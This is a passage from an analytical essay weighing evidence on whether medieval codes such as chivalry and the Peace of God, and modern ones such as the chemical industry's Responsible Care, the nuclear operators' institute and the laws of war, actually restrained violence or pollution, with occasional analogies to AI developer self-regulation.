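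Wavrin's story shows how far the profit motive could protect a prisoner. A soldier would lose money by killing his captive, but the king risked losing the battle, and perhaps his life, if the prisoners picked up weapons behind his lines. The king's share of their ransoms was small compared with that risk.

### Villages and towns

In the autumn of 1355 Edward, the Black Prince, eldest son of Edward III of England, led an army from Bordeaux past Toulouse and Carcassonne to Narbonne. According to Mary Ann Bernal's blog, he picked towns where he could do the most damage with the least resistance, and his troops looted, burned and killed. Sir John Wingfield, who served with him, wrote proudly to the bishop of Winchester that there had never been such "loss nor destruction". The army destroyed towns deliberately, because a burned town could pay no taxes to the French king. There is no reliable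 count of the dead. Contemporaries still admired the prince as a model knight.

Kings did issue orders to protect civilians. *The evolution of medieval warfare* (Notes from the UK, 2025) reports that Edward III forbade his soldiers to burn towns in France, sack churches or harm women, children and old people. Henry V ordered his men to spare churches and unarmed clergy and not to rape women. The article treats these orders as better evidence that soldiers were doing such things than that they stopped, and Edward's own son burned towns across southern France.

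The most notorious case is Limoges. In the summer of 1370 its bishop, a friend of the prince, went over to the French and let a garrison into the part of the town called the City. The prince took it by storm on 19 September. According to the chronicler Jean Froissart, his men killed more than 3,000 men, women and children, many of them on their knees begging for mercy. Ville de Limoges, the town's website, treats the pillage and burning as fairly certain and the massacre as much less so.

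Pépin (2023), in *The Sack of the “City” of Limoges (1370) Reconsidered*, estimates the civilian deaths using a letter that Edward the Black Prince wrote three days after the assault, a calculation Foddy explains in *Was Edward the Black Prince really a nasty piece of work*. The prince reported taking 200 knights and men-at-arms prisoner. Another source puts the garrison at 300, which implies that 100 soldiers died. A writer at the abbey of Saint-Martial in Limoges put the total dead at about 300, which implies that about 200 civilians died.

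This estimate is more believable than Froissart's, because the abbey was next to the City and Froissart wrote from a distance. But it combines round numbers from three sources and assumes that no soldier escaped. If 50 escaped, 50 soldiers and 250 civilians died. The prince's letter does not mention a massacre, but he was reporting a success to a powerful lord and had no reason to dwell on one. Even on Pépin's figures, two-thirds of the garrison survived as prisoners, as did the bishop whose change of sides had caused the attack.

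Gillingham thinks the end of slave-raiding was nevertheless an important gain for ordinary people. In 1138 a Scottish army invaded northern England. The chronicler Richard of Hexham says that the invaders killed babies in their cradles and men in front of their wives, then drove the women away roped together. Richard was a hostile witness, but Gillingham points out that slave raiders elsewhere also killed anyone who resisted or slowed them down. Afterwards a papal legate persuaded the Scottish leaders to free their captives and promise to spare women, children, the sick and the old in future wars.

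By about 1200 slave-raiding in Britain and Ireland had ended. Gillingham counts this as the core of chivalry and thinks it mainly benefited women, and children old enough to work, while ordinary soldiers gained little or nothing. It is less clear how much credit knights deserve. Churchmen had campaigned against the slave trade, and Gillingham himself notes that a growing population made other kinds of labour more attractive. Raiders may therefore have stopped partly because slaves had become less valuable.

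### Two papal bans

The Church also tried to restrict what knights did to one another. A twelfth-century tournament was a mock battle, often fought across open country, in which teams of knights tried to capture opponents and win their horses and ransoms. A council under Pope Innocent II banned tournaments in 1130 because men died in them. The only penalty was to deny church burial to anyone killed in one, though a dying man could still receive the last rites. Later councils repeated the ban, but knights disagreed with it and continued to take part.

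Tournaments offered knights money, fame and practice. Gillingham thinks they also taught knights how to capture opponents alive and how to surrender, and Ambühl quotes Maurice Keen making a similar point. If so, the Church was trying to suppress events where knights learned to spare one another.

Kings had their own reason to dislike tournaments, since a large gathering of armed men could turn into a rebellion. Tournaments were illegal in England until the 1190s, so English knights went to France for them. Richard I then licensed them at five sites and charged participants a fee. The royal ban had at least driven knights abroad, because the king had officers who could act against them while they were alive. Pope John XXII lifted the Church's ban in 1316, after 186 years, partly because it was discouraging knights from going on crusade.

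The other rule dates from 1139, when a general council in Rome forbade crossbowmen and archers to use their skills against Christians, on pain of anathema. Kings and lords went on hiring crossbowmen, and Richard I, who used them heavily, died of a crossbow wound in 1199. This conduct does not support the popular explanation that nobles wanted the ban because a crossbow let a commoner kill a knight through his mail. A ruler who gave up crossbows while his enemies kept them would have been at a disadvantage in every siege, and the Church could not make those enemies give them up.

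Even the Church's representatives did not insist on the rule. Before the battle of Lincoln in 1217, a papal legate blessed the royalist army, which included Fawkes de Bréauté's crossbowmen. Fawkes ordered them to shoot only the horses. The order came from the knights' own customs, and it also left the riders alive to pay ransoms. That restraint did not last. Strickland notes that massed English archers helped cause enormous losses among the French nobility at Crécy, Poitiers and Agincourt.

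### Did chivalry restrain violence or encourage it?

Maurice Keen argued in 1965 that late medieval soldiers followed a coherent international code, the law of arms, which protected prisoners' lives and kept ransoms fair. He accepted that they often broke it, but thought that men who bothered to look for loopholes must have had some respect for it. Ambühl finds this too generous. Keen relied on Honoré Bonet's *The Tree of Battles*, a late fourteenth-century legal treatise that recommends mercy to a captured commander but also says that his captor may do as he likes with him. Ambühl sides with the historian Nicholas Wright, who reads the book as a proposal for reform. The court cases support Keen in that soldiers clearly recognised rules about who owned a prisoner, but they are much weaker evidence that any law kept the prisoner alive.

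Richard Kaeuper emphasises the violence that knights admired. In *Medieval Chivalry* (2016), he writes that chivalry made the warrior's tough practice "possible and profitable". He told the University of Rochester that knighthood was a very bloody profession and that knights admired it "to excess". According to a review of his earlier book, *Chivalry and Violence in Medieval Europe*, medieval writers forgave the bravest fighters almost anything. Much of Kaeuper's evidence comes from romances and other literature, which show what knights admired and worried about but not how often they killed. Prestwich (2010), in *Richard W. Kaeuper. Holy Warriors*, writes that one way to reconcile the pious ideals with the brutality is to argue that the code applied only between knightly equals.

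Gillingham and Kaeuper disagree less than they seem to. Gillingham compares chivalrous warfare with earlier slave raids and massacres, while Kaeuper compares it with the romantic nineteenth-century picture of knights. Chivalry could also have made each battle less deadly while giving men more reason to fight. Strickland describes how William the Conqueror's army besieged the castle of Sainte-Suzanne from 1083 to 1085. Knights came from as far away as Aquitaine and Burgundy to help the defenders because they hoped to capture rich Normans. The newcomers prolonged the war, and several made fortunes.

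If ransom halved the deaths in each fight but tripled the number of fights, total deaths would rise by half. Nobody has the figures to say which effect was larger. Villagers had nothing to gain from ransom, and a longer war meant more foraging and burning for them.

### Belief, reciprocity or money

Knights may have spared one another because they shared a faith and an idea of honour, because they feared retaliation, or because they wanted ransoms. The cases below help separate these motives. Both sides were Christian in all of them.

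| People at the enemy's mercy | Worth a good ransom? | Could their side retaliate in kind? | What usually happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knights at Brémule, 1119 | Yes | Yes | Capture |
| Welsh captives of the Anglo-Normans, twelfth century | Seldom | Yes | Often death or mutilation |
| Rebel nobles at Evesham, 1265 | Yes | Yes | Death for many |
| French knights at Courtrai, 1302 | Yes | Yes | Death |
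| Villagers in the path of a raid | Seldom | No | Loss of goods, sometimes death |
| Common soldiers, fifteenth century | A little | Yes | Often ransom, sometimes death |

Shared religion cannot explain the pattern by itself, because the Welsh and the villagers were Christians too. Ransom did not require a shared religion either. Strickland describes how Vikings, many of them pagan, ransomed a Frankish abbot and several Irish kings. But belief in honour did make the system cheaper, because a captor who trusted his prisoner's word did not have to pay for a guard. In 1098 King William Rufus released captured knights on parole, and when his advisers warned that they might escape, he replied that a knight who broke his word would be despised for ever.

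Retaliation worked best when each side held prisoners the other wanted back. In 1429 the English besieging Orléans detained some French heralds and may have intended to kill them. The French commander threatened to execute the English heralds he held, and the heralds on both sides went home safely. Threats could also fail, as at Senlis in 1418, where the besiegers beheaded four hostages and the garrison beheaded sixteen captives in return.

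As in the repeated game between two lords, a soldier had more reason to show mercy if he expected to need it later. One English sergeant, Jean Rousselet, claimed that the enemy had captured him fourteen times. *Ransoming prisoners of war became widespread in the Hundred Years War* (2013) quotes Ambühl's argument that common soldiers treated one another better as they captured one another more often. Ambühl adds that even a small ransom had come to seem worthwhile. Villagers held no prisoners to exchange, so they had nothing to threaten a raider with.

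Money best explains whom knights spared. It explains the danger to men who could not pay and the spread of ransom to commoners in the fifteenth century, which the University of Southampton's *War was a money-spinner for the rank-and-file soldier* (2013) reports. It also helps to explain the cruelty of war in Wales, where Strickland thinks a shortage of castles and coin made ransom difficult. Anglo-Norman contempt for the Welsh as barbarians also contributed, as did Welsh killings of Anglo-Norman captives, and retaliation kept the cruelty going on both sides.

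Even a large ransom might not save a man whose survival threatened his captor's throne. Gillingham finds that after the battle of Evesham, nobles on the losing side of English civil wars risked being killed in the fighting or executed soon after, while English soldiers abroad still ransomed Frenchmen. A French lord who paid and went home might fight again, but an English rival might come back and take the crown. Strickland notes that in the Wars of the Roses, the fifteenth-century struggle for the English throne, the rivals tried to spare common soldiers but executed captured nobles.

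## Counts of violent death and political stability

Chroniclers recorded the killings they found memorable, so their accounts cannot show how often noblemen died by violence or whether that changed as the codes spread. Economists and criminologists have tried to measure this by counting deaths and reigns over many centuries. Most of their figures concern nobles and kings, who left the best records.

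### How many noblemen died in battle

The largest count comes from the economic historian Neil Cummins, whose *Longevity and the Rise of the West* (2014) used family trees that the Church of Jesus Christ of Latter-day Saints has put online. The trees cover about 1.3 million people. Cummins could work out an age at death of over 20 for 121,524 of them, and 76,403 had an exact date of death. About 30 per cent of the noblemen died in battle before 1550 and less than 5 per cent afterwards, with a sharp fall between 1500 and 1600.

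Cummins had to infer battle deaths from shared dates of death. If 30 people in a tree died in the same year and their deaths fell at random, there would be about a 70 per cent chance that two of them died on the same day, but only a 3 per cent chance that three did. Three deaths on one day in such a year therefore suggest a battle. Cummins counted deaths on a shared date as probably violent when the chance of such a coincidence was below one half. In the main European tree, the ten most common dates of death were all dates of battles. Flodden accounted for 88 of the 148 dated deaths in 1513, and Agincourt for 83 of the 154 in 1415.

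The cut-off of one half is lenient. In a year with 22 dated deaths, the chance that at least two fall on the same day by luck is about 48 per cent, so the rule would class any such pair as violent. The method also counts deaths in disasters such as the sinking of the *White Ship* in 1120, which drowned Henry I's heir. In the tree for one Leicestershire parish, it classed nearly 32 per cent of women's deaths as violent because the recorded dates were those of burials, which tended to bunch together. Cummins dropped the parish. In the other trees, the rate for women was much lower than for men and showed no trend. This is reassuring, because wrongly classed deaths should be about equally common in both sexes.

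The deaths that the method misses matter more for judging the Peace and Truce. It counts a man who died alone in a skirmish, or of his wounds a week later, as having died peacefully. The ten most common dates all fall between 1302 and 1690, and most belong to wars between kings or princes, who usually exempted themselves from the Truce. The small wars between neighbours that the Truce was meant to limit might kill one or two nobles at a time. The early sample is also small, with only 1,690 people from before 1000. Even the great battles are poorly covered. About a thousand French knights and nobles died at Courtrai in 1302, but the main tree has only 15 people who died that day.

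The figure of 30 per cent may also be too high, because it is a share of only the men whose exact date of death is known. Deaths in a well-known battle such as Agincourt are easier to date than the natural deaths of minor lords, so they are more likely to be counted. This may be one reason why the figure is so hard to reconcile with Gillingham's finding that very few noble knights died in battle on English soil in the two centuries after Hastings.

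### The murder of kings

The deaths of kings are better documented. In *Killing Kings*, Eisner (2011) studied 1,513 monarchs in 45 European monarchies between 600 and 1800. About 22 per cent died violently, which according to the University of Cambridge includes accidents, battle deaths and killings. About 15 per cent, or roughly 227 monarchs, were murdered. This is a rate of 1,000 murders per 100,000 years of rule, or about a one in a hundred chance of being murdered in any given year. Both murders and battle deaths became significantly less common between the early Middle Ages and 1800.

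This decline is hard to link to a particular code. The sample averages about 126 monarchs a century, of whom about 19 would have been murdered at the overall rate. A fall from 19 murders in one century to 13 in the next could easily be chance. Many of the killers also wanted the throne, as Enrique of Trastámara did when he killed his half-brother, King Pedro of Castile, in 1369. The Peace of God barely addressed disputed successions, and ransom did not reliably protect a rival for the crown.

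Baten, Keywood and Wamser use the killing of rulers between 500 and 1900 as a proxy for all violence among elites, both in war and between individuals, and compare it with the strength of states. They take up Steven Pinker's argument that states reduce violence. One piece of evidence is that even in the deadly early twentieth century, violence killed 144 people per 100,000 a year in Germany and 135 in Russia, less than a third of the rate in a group of 27 societies without states. If stronger medieval kingdoms had fewer murdered kings, however, causation could run in either direction, since murdering a king also weakens his state.

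Eisner also collected estimates of homicide in whole populations, mostly from coroners' and court records. These put the rate at tens of killings per 100,000 people a year in the later Middle Ages and about one by the middle of the twentieth century. Most of the fall came after 1500. The records begin in the thirteenth century at the earliest, more than two hundred years after Charroux, so they cannot show whether homicide changed when the Peace began.

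### How long rulers stayed in power

Salter and Young's one statistical argument for the Peace is that Christian kings came to reign longer than Muslim sultans. They take it from Blaydes and Chaney's *The Feudal Revolution and Europe's Rise* (2013). Rulers in the two regions lasted about equally long in the eighth century, but Christian kings later lasted longer, partly because fewer of them were overthrown. Blaydes and Chaney attribute this to how rulers raised armies. European kings depended on their own landholders for troops and had to bargain with them, and they argue that the limits these lords placed on a king also made his throne more secure. Sultans relied on mamluks, slave soldiers from outside the Muslim world, so local notables had less power to bargain.

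Koyama (2025), in *Feudalism as a Contested Concept in Historical Political Economy*, admires the finding but says that historians seem to have ignored it. Many historians reject the word "feudalism" altogether because it has been applied to such different societies. They would probably also object to some of the history in Blaydes and Chaney, who describe the mounted charge with lances as a reason early medieval kings needed wealthy horsemen. Koyama dates that way of fighting to the late eleventh or early twelfth century, after European reigns had begun to lengthen, which on Koyama's reading happened some time in the tenth century.

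A long reign is also weak evidence of how safe the countryside was. Robert II, Henry I and Philip I of France ruled in succession from 996 to 1108, for 35, 29 and 48 years. During that time, castellans in much of the kingdom did largely as they pleased. These kings may have lasted partly because they were too weak for anyone to gain much by removing them.

### Comparing places with and without the Church's institutions

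Comparing places that held peace councils with places that did not would be more informative. Political scientists have made similar comparisons for other church institutions. Doucette (2020), in *The Diffusion of Urban Medieval Representation*, tests whether the Dominicans, an order of friars that governed itself partly through elected representatives, spread the practice to the towns where they settled. The study uses a difference-in-differences design, which compares changes over time in two groups. If, for example, the share of towns with representative government rose from 10 to 40 per cent where the friars settled and from 10 to 25 per cent elsewhere, the friars' estimated effect would be the extra 15 points. This estimate is valid only if both groups would have changed by the same amount without the friars.

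Doucette finds that Dominican houses encouraged representative government. New Rambler Review's *Inventing a State*, which reviews a 2022 book by Jørgen Møller and Doucette, adds that Franciscan houses had no such effect. The Franciscans were also friars but had no formal system of representation. This makes it less likely that friars in general just chose towns that were already changing.

The book also connects the spread of monastic reform from Cluny with the growth of self-governing towns. An abbot of Cluny helped promote the Truce, so this comes fairly close to the Peace movement, but the outcome studied is still town government. *Papal Correspondence* (Doucette and Møller 2025) also examines self-government, in relation to Pope Gregory VII's network. *Tilly Goes to Church* uses data on papal conflicts and finds them closely associated with Europe's political fragmentation. It argues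 that the Church deliberately split up secular power by making alliances, paying for proxy wars and launching crusades. If so, some regions had bishops preaching peace while popes paid for wars, and a count of deaths would combine the effects of both.

None of these studies measures how a peace council affected violence. To apply Doucette's design to the Peace, a researcher would need to know which places each council covered and how violent they were before and afterwards. Goetz's map of coverage rests partly on guesswork, and nobody has a yearly record of violence for the tenth century. The design's central assumption would also be doubtful, since councils tended to meet where violence was worst. If violence there had already peaked, a researcher using this design would credit the bishops with a decline that would have happened anyway.

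A researcher who misunderstands the period can draw wrong conclusions even from good data. In *Getting the Context Right in Quantitative Historical Analysis*, Møller and Skaaning (2024) make this criticism of Bruce and Ethan Bueno de Mesquita's study of the Investiture Controversy, the struggle between popes and rulers over who appointed bishops. A similar mistake in a study of the Peace would be to count every seizure of cattle as lawless plunder. Stephen White argues that some seizures were moves in a legal dispute.

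### What the timing shows

The measures changed at very different times:

| Measure | When it changed | How this fits the codes and the growth of states |
|---|---|---|
| Noblemen dying in battle | Fell between 1500 and 1600 | About five centuries after Charroux and after the main age of chivalry, as states built larger armies |
| Monarchs dying by murder or in battle | Fell between the early Middle Ages and 1800 | Too long a period to credit one cause |
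| Length of European reigns | Pulled ahead of Muslim reigns after the eighth century | Probably began before the first peace councils |
| Homicide in whole populations | Fell mostly after 1500 | Fits the growth of states better, but the records begin too late to test the Peace |

The fall in noblemen's battle deaths matches the growth of states most closely, but states had not necessarily made war gentler. Sixteenth-century rulers fought with artillery and large forces of infantry, and more of their nobles served as officers, often behind the front line, so noble deaths could fall while deaths among common soldiers rose.

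A late decline also does not prove that the earlier codes did nothing, because a small effect might not show up in these figures. Suppose that around the year 1000, 30 in every 100 noblemen died violently, 25 in the wars of kings and princes and 5 in feuds between neighbours. If the Truce prevented two of the five feud deaths, the total would fall to 28. With a sample of 300 men, the margin of error would be about five points either way, too wide to distinguish this fall from chance.

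The codes may also have stopped violence from rising. If more castles and bigger armies would have pushed the share from 30 to 40 per cent, and the codes kept it at 30, a graph would show no change. Some effects may also have come later, through the dukes and kings who borrowed rules from the Peace.

But the line would also have been level if men had ignored the codes, so these possibilities are not evidence that the codes worked. Cummins's figures make it unlikely that the Peace or chivalry brought a large and lasting fall in noble deaths in major battles. They don't show whether either code reduced smaller feuds.

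### The missing villagers

The Peace claimed to protect peasants, but almost none of these figures include them. Cummins makes no claim about the general population. Records of ordinary people's lives are sparse until more than five centuries after Charroux. In 1538, Thomas Cromwell ordered churches in England and Wales to register births, marriages and deaths, and parts of the Continent adopted similar rules around the same time.

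Nobles' deaths are a poor substitute for deaths in the wider population. In Cummins's family trees, deaths in plague years were typically one and a half to two times the normal level, while burials in the city of Siena in 1363 reached almost 30 times the normal level. War could create just as large a difference, since ransom protected knights but not villagers. Noble deaths could therefore have fallen while villagers were no safer, or even in more danger.

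Other sources fill only part of the gap. Coroners investigated some killings of ordinary people, but they probably did not record most of the villagers who died when an army passed through. Archaeologists can look for weapon injuries on skeletons, but many fatal wounds leave no mark on bone, and village graves are often hard to date closely enough to place them before or after a council.

A complete list of violent deaths would still miss much of what the bishops were trying to prevent, such as the theft of livestock. It would not include a family that starved in spring after losing its ox the previous autumn, or show that another family kept its ox because a knight had honoured his oath.

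## Modern studies of industry codes and the laws of war

Modern codes can be studied with data that don't exist for medieval ones. American factories have had to report their toxic emissions to the federal government since 1987, so researchers can compare companies that joined a voluntary code with companies that stayed out. Twentieth-century wars also left much better records than medieval wars, so researchers can check how armies behaved when the enemy could retaliate in kind and when it could not.

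### A chemical industry code without penalties

In 1984 a gas leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. It damaged the reputation of every chemical company, because most Americans did not distinguish between firms. Favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 per cent in 1980 to 14 per cent in 1990. In October 1989 the main American trade body, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, created Responsible Care, a code that all its members had to adopt.

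The code contained more than 100 management practices but set no pollution targets. King and Lenox point out in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* that a company could meet the requirement to cut waste by redesigning a production process or by using less paper in its offices. AI developers have similar freedom when they choose their own danger thresholds. Each chemical company assessed its own progress once a year, and its chief executive signed the report. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". No outsider had to check these assessments, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

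In a 2000 study, King and Lenox followed 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by how poisonous it was, so a pound of arsenic counted for far more than a pound of rubbing alcohol. They then worked out how much a plant of a given size and product would normally release, and scored each plant by how far its releases were above or below that amount.

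The 130 companies in the programme in 1990 were dirtier than similar companies outside it, and they also tended to work in dirtier branches of the industry. After that, a member's yearly improvement was 0.045 smaller than a non-member's on King and Lenox's scale, where a typical company's score moved by about 0.4 from year to year. From 1990, non-members' yearly cuts in total emissions were about 11 percentage points larger than before, while members' were only about 2 points larger.

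This result does not prove that joining made companies worse. When King and Lenox compared each company only with itself over time, the difference between members and non-members was no longer statistically significant. That comparison relies on the few companies that joined or left after 1990, so it could easily miss a real effect. King and Lenox also suggest that the code may have helped indirectly, if campaigners shifted their focus to companies that had not joined. The industry's toxicity-weighted emissions fell by nearly half over the period. In the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002), Lenox attributed the drop mainly to public pressure and more efficient production.

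### Correcting for who joined

If dirty companies are more likely to join, a simple comparison may make the code seem responsible for problems they already had. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, tried to remove this bias with data on 3,278 plants from 1988 to 2001. They looked for things that made a company more likely to join but should not have affected pollution at the plant being studied. Suppose Dow Chemical faces strict local demands at a plant in New Jersey. It will have to clean up there anyway, so joining the code costs it less, but those demands do not directly change what its plant in Louisiana releases. If Louisiana plants whose owners face such demands elsewhere end up cleaner than other Louisiana plants, the difference can be attributed to the code.

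Membership appeared to increase pollution. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger estimate that members' plants released 15.9 per cent more toxicity-weighted pollution than equivalent plants outside the programme. Pollution at the average plant was falling by 4 per cent a year, so the difference was equal to more than three years of reductions.

An earlier version of the same study, Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, used fewer plants and measured air pollution per employee. In a simple comparison, members polluted roughly 20 per cent more than non-members, but correcting for self-selection reduced the gap to between 3 and 5 per cent, too little to distinguish from zero. The plausible range ran from a 2 per cent reduction in pollution to a 12 per cent increase. So it is fairly safe to say that Responsible Care did not noticeably reduce its members' pollution in these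 years. Whether it increased pollution is less certain, because the result changed with the sample and the measure.

The correction also has weak points. It assumes that companies do not carry cleaner technology from one plant to another. If they did, the code should have looked better than it was, which makes the poor result more convincing. The correction also relies partly on whether a company had belonged to the trade association before 1989. Long-standing members may have owned older plants that were harder to clean up, which would have made the code look worse.

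### Free riders and weak performers

A better reputation for the industry helps every company in it, including those that did nothing to earn it. If a $10 million clean-up is worth $100 million to the industry, a company with a fifth of the industry gains $20 million and has good reason to pay for it. A company with a hundredth gains only $1 million, so it is better off free riding, or leaving the clean-up to others. Lenox (2004), in *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities*, attributes the problem to the whole industry often suffering when self-regulation fails. According to the Australian Institute of Criminology's *Policing pollution*, most firms may ultimately comply voluntarily only if the minority who free ride are forced to follow the code.

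Weak performers have a further reason to join. Suppose a clean company's reputation is worth 8 and a dirty one's is worth 2 when the public can tell them apart. If a code makes all its members look alike, and half are clean, each member's reputation is worth 5. The dirty company gains 3 by joining and the clean one loses 3. This is adverse selection, in which a promise attracts those least likely to keep it. It requires that outsiders can't see which members follow the code.

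Responsible Care fits this account only in part. King and Lenox found no sign that clean companies were leaving or that dirty ones were rushing to join after 1990. Large and well-known companies joined more often than others, probably because they had the most to lose from another Bhopal. Attracting the worst offenders is also not a flaw in a code, since they have the most room to improve. The bishops who preached the Peace of God wanted robbers to swear to it. Responsible Care's weakness was that nobody in the programme could make a dirty company change after it joined.

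### What certification changed

The association tightened the programme in the early 2000s. In a reply to Lenox's findings printed by the Duke Chronicle, the industry said that a modern management system had replaced the old codes and that outsiders would verify a new security programme. According to *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation*, independent certification became compulsory for all members in 2005. Andrew King says in the Tuck School of Business' *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that a federal report credited his research with Lenox with a direct role in improving the programme.

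Members were therefore no longer the only judges of their own conduct. But certifying that a company has a proper system for managing pollution does not show that its pollution is falling. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger use data only up to 2001, and limit their warning to programmes without independent certification, like the old Responsible Care. Researchers also disagree about voluntary pollution schemes in general. Vidovic, Khanna and Delgado (2013) cite some studies that found them quite effective and others that found them useless or harmful.

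### The nuclear industry after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Later that year the American companies that ran nuclear power plants founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations to set standards and inspect their plants. Joseph Rees called his 1994 book about the institute *Hostages of Each Other* because another serious accident at any plant could have turned the public and the government against all the companies. King and Lenox report that Rees considered the institute highly successful in reducing the risk of accidents.

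To inspect each plant, the institute sends teams that include experienced staff from other companies, who know what a well-run control room looks like and are hard to fool with paperwork. The institute grades the plant and keeps its reports from the public, but the industry's chief executives learn the grades when they meet. The head of a badly run plant has to face the people whose businesses he is endangering. A poor grade also costs money, because the industry's mutual insurer considers the grades when setting premiums.

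If none of this worked, the institute could turn to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the federal agency that licenses reactors. King and Lenox say that it had twice passed its own assessment to the commission, which then carried out an inspection and in one case ordered a shutdown. Rees calls the commission a "regulatory gorilla in the closet". Although the institute had made only two such disclosures, every chief executive knew that it could make another. Bishop Lambert of Arras was in a similar position when he asked the countess of Flanders to deal with her official, although he had to ask because his own penalty had already failed.

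The nuclear companies also had less reason to cheat than chemical companies did. There were fewer of them, and government regulation limited competition between them, so a company that spent more on safety was unlikely to lose customers to one that spent less. They also needed to prevent another meltdown, which advertising could not do. Chemical companies were mainly protecting a shared reputation, and King and Lenox note that a trade association can do that by influencing public opinion without reducing pollution.

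The evidence for the institute's success is much weaker than the evidence against Responsible Care. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger observe that in concentrated industries almost every company tends to adopt a code at about the same time, which leaves no companies outside the code for comparison. The commission also tightened its own rules after Three Mile Island, and operators had learned from the accident. Plants might therefore have become safer without the institute, and no study can establish whether they would have. Some proposals for an AI standards body would copy the institute, and they rely largely on one careful case study.

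### Promises made under inspection

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, examined when promises to self-regulate led to better compliance at American industrial sites subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. Sites were more likely to keep their promises when regulators closely watched them and their competitors. Sites with a poor record were significantly less likely to keep theirs.

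Their most surprising finding is that sites also kept their promises more often if they had made them without an explicit threat of sanctions. Short and Toffel think that heavy-handed threats can undermine a company's own wish to behave well. A simpler explanation is that threats change who promises. A company that volunteers without being threatened may have intended to improve anyway, while one that signs to avoid a penalty may do only as much as it must. The lords of Limoges, whom Bishop Jordan threatened with the loss of church services in 1031, would have been more like the company avoiding a penalty.

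Under either explanation, a regulator can let companies decide without threats whether to sign, and still closely inspect those that do. Short and Toffel conclude that self-regulation cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

### Armies that could answer in kind

The laws of war are treaties that limit what armies may do to each other and to civilians. Governments choose whether to ratify them, and once a war has begun, no higher power can reliably enforce them. They are closer to the peace oaths than any industry code is, because the people bound by them carry weapons. *The Laws of War as an International Institution* (Morrow 2009) examines compliance in every war between states from the Boxer Rebellion of 1900 to the Gulf War of 1991.

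Each case in the study is one state's conduct towards one enemy on one subject, such as how France treated German prisoners in the First World War. The nine subjects include prisoners, civilians, chemical weapons and aerial bombing. Morrow's team searched histories and press reports, scored how serious each state's violations were and how often they occurred, each from one to four, and combined the scores into four levels of compliance.

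| Level of compliance | Conduct | Share of 947 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Full | No reported violations | 41% |
| High | Minor violations, or major ones that were infrequent | 32% |
| Low | Frequent major violations, though the state did not ignore the rule entirely | 21% |
| None | Major violations so frequent that the rule meant nothing | 6% |

These figures probably overstate how well armies complied. "High" compliance can include some major violations, and soldiers who commit atrocities try to hide them. When Morrow had no information about a state's conduct, he usually assumed that it had committed a few violations, but the 947 cases exclude most of those guesses.

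Compliance varied more by subject than by anything else Morrow measured. States complied best with the rules on chemical and biological weapons, followed in order by those on ceasefires, conduct at sea, bombing, cultural property, the wounded, prisoners of war and civilians. Morrow's main explanation is that a soldier cannot use poison gas unless his commanders give it to him, whereas any soldier with a rifle can shoot a prisoner or rob a farmhouse, so a government that wants to keep its promise may still fail to control its men. Training or releasing an AI model is more like using gas, because few people can authorise it, so a developer's breach of a pause pledge would be hard to blame on a disobedient engineer.

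Civilians had a further disadvantage, since they usually could not retaliate against the army that harmed them. This fits the theory that a strong party has little reason to spare victims who cannot strike back. But civilians were also the easiest people for individual soldiers to harm, and a ranking by subject cannot separate the two causes. Prisoners fared almost as badly, even though their own side often held prisoners too and could retaliate. This suggests that poor control over soldiers explains much of the pattern.

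### Did retaliation keep the rules alive?

Enemies tended to treat each other alike. In 580 of 1,066 cases both sides were at the same level of compliance, and in only 76 did they differ by more than one level. When both had ratified the relevant treaty and one side went from full compliance to none, the other's compliance fell by about one level, roughly the difference in compliance between the rules on gas and the rules on civilians. The ransom customs of medieval knights depended on similar expectations of reciprocity.

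Two armies in the same brutal war might also behave alike for reasons unrelated to retaliation. Morrow used statistical corrections for this, and his team recorded the date of each side's first violation where they could find it. But each score covers a whole war, so the data cannot show how the two sides responded to each other's violations after the first ones. The data also cannot show how often fear of retaliation deterred violations, because a war in which both sides kept the rules out of fear looks the same as one in which neither wanted to break them.

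One exception to this pattern of retaliation was North Korea, which did not answer the bombing of its cities in the Korean War but had almost no means of doing so. States that could retaliate held back much less often. Morrow found only seven cases of a state that continued to treat enemy wounded humanely while the enemy committed frequent major violations. He also found little sign that states retaliated by breaking a different rule, so the breakdown of one rule did not usually lead to the breakdown of others.

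The balance of power between the two states mattered surprisingly little. Among states that had not ratified a treaty, stronger ones behaved somewhat worse, but this tendency almost disappeared when both sides had ratified. This seems to contradict the simple theory that overwhelming strength removes the reason for restraint. However, a weaker state may still hold prisoners its enemy wants back. Morrow's measure also compares whole countries, while the theory concerns a soldier and the villager in front of him, whom a powerful government far away may do little to help.

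### What ratification reveals

Morrow's earlier article, *When Do States Follow the Laws of War?* (2007), treats ratification by a democracy as a signal that it intends to comply. Democracies that had ratified a treaty complied with it better, while democracies that hadn't ratified had the worst record of any group. About a third of that difference came from bombing, which democracies did a great deal and no treaty in force covered. For other governments, ratification on its own had little effect on compliance.

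A government that ratifies a treaty because it already means to comply might have behaved just as well without it. In *Gaming the Laws of War*, a review of Morrow's 2014 book, Chilton stresses that in Morrow's theory treaties matter because they reveal what states want, not because they change it. A treaty could still have an effect if two enemies willing to show restraint learn from it that each expects restraint from the other, as two lords might from a public oath.

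The best illustration of the argument, which Chilton describes, comes from German prison camps in the Second World War, where about 4 per cent of Western soldiers died, compared with 57 per cent of Soviet soldiers. Germany and the Western powers had ratified the treaties on prisoners, but the Soviet Union had not. However, the Nazi government also regarded Slavs as inferior and planned its eastern war as one of conquest and destruction, so Soviet ratification might have saved few of these prisoners. Chilton also doubts how far the findings apply today, when almost every state has ratified the main treaties and most wars take place within countries.

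### Conditions that recur

The four codes differ most in who could see a breach and who could impose consequences for it. They also differ in how the choice to join affects the evidence.

| Code | Who could detect a breach? | Who could punish it? | How selection distorts the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responsible Care before certification | Mainly the company itself | Nobody, in practice | Dirtier companies joined, so the code may look worse than it was |
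| Institute of Nuclear Power Operations | Inspectors from rival plants | Other chief executives, the insurer and the regulator | Almost everyone joined, so there is no comparison group |
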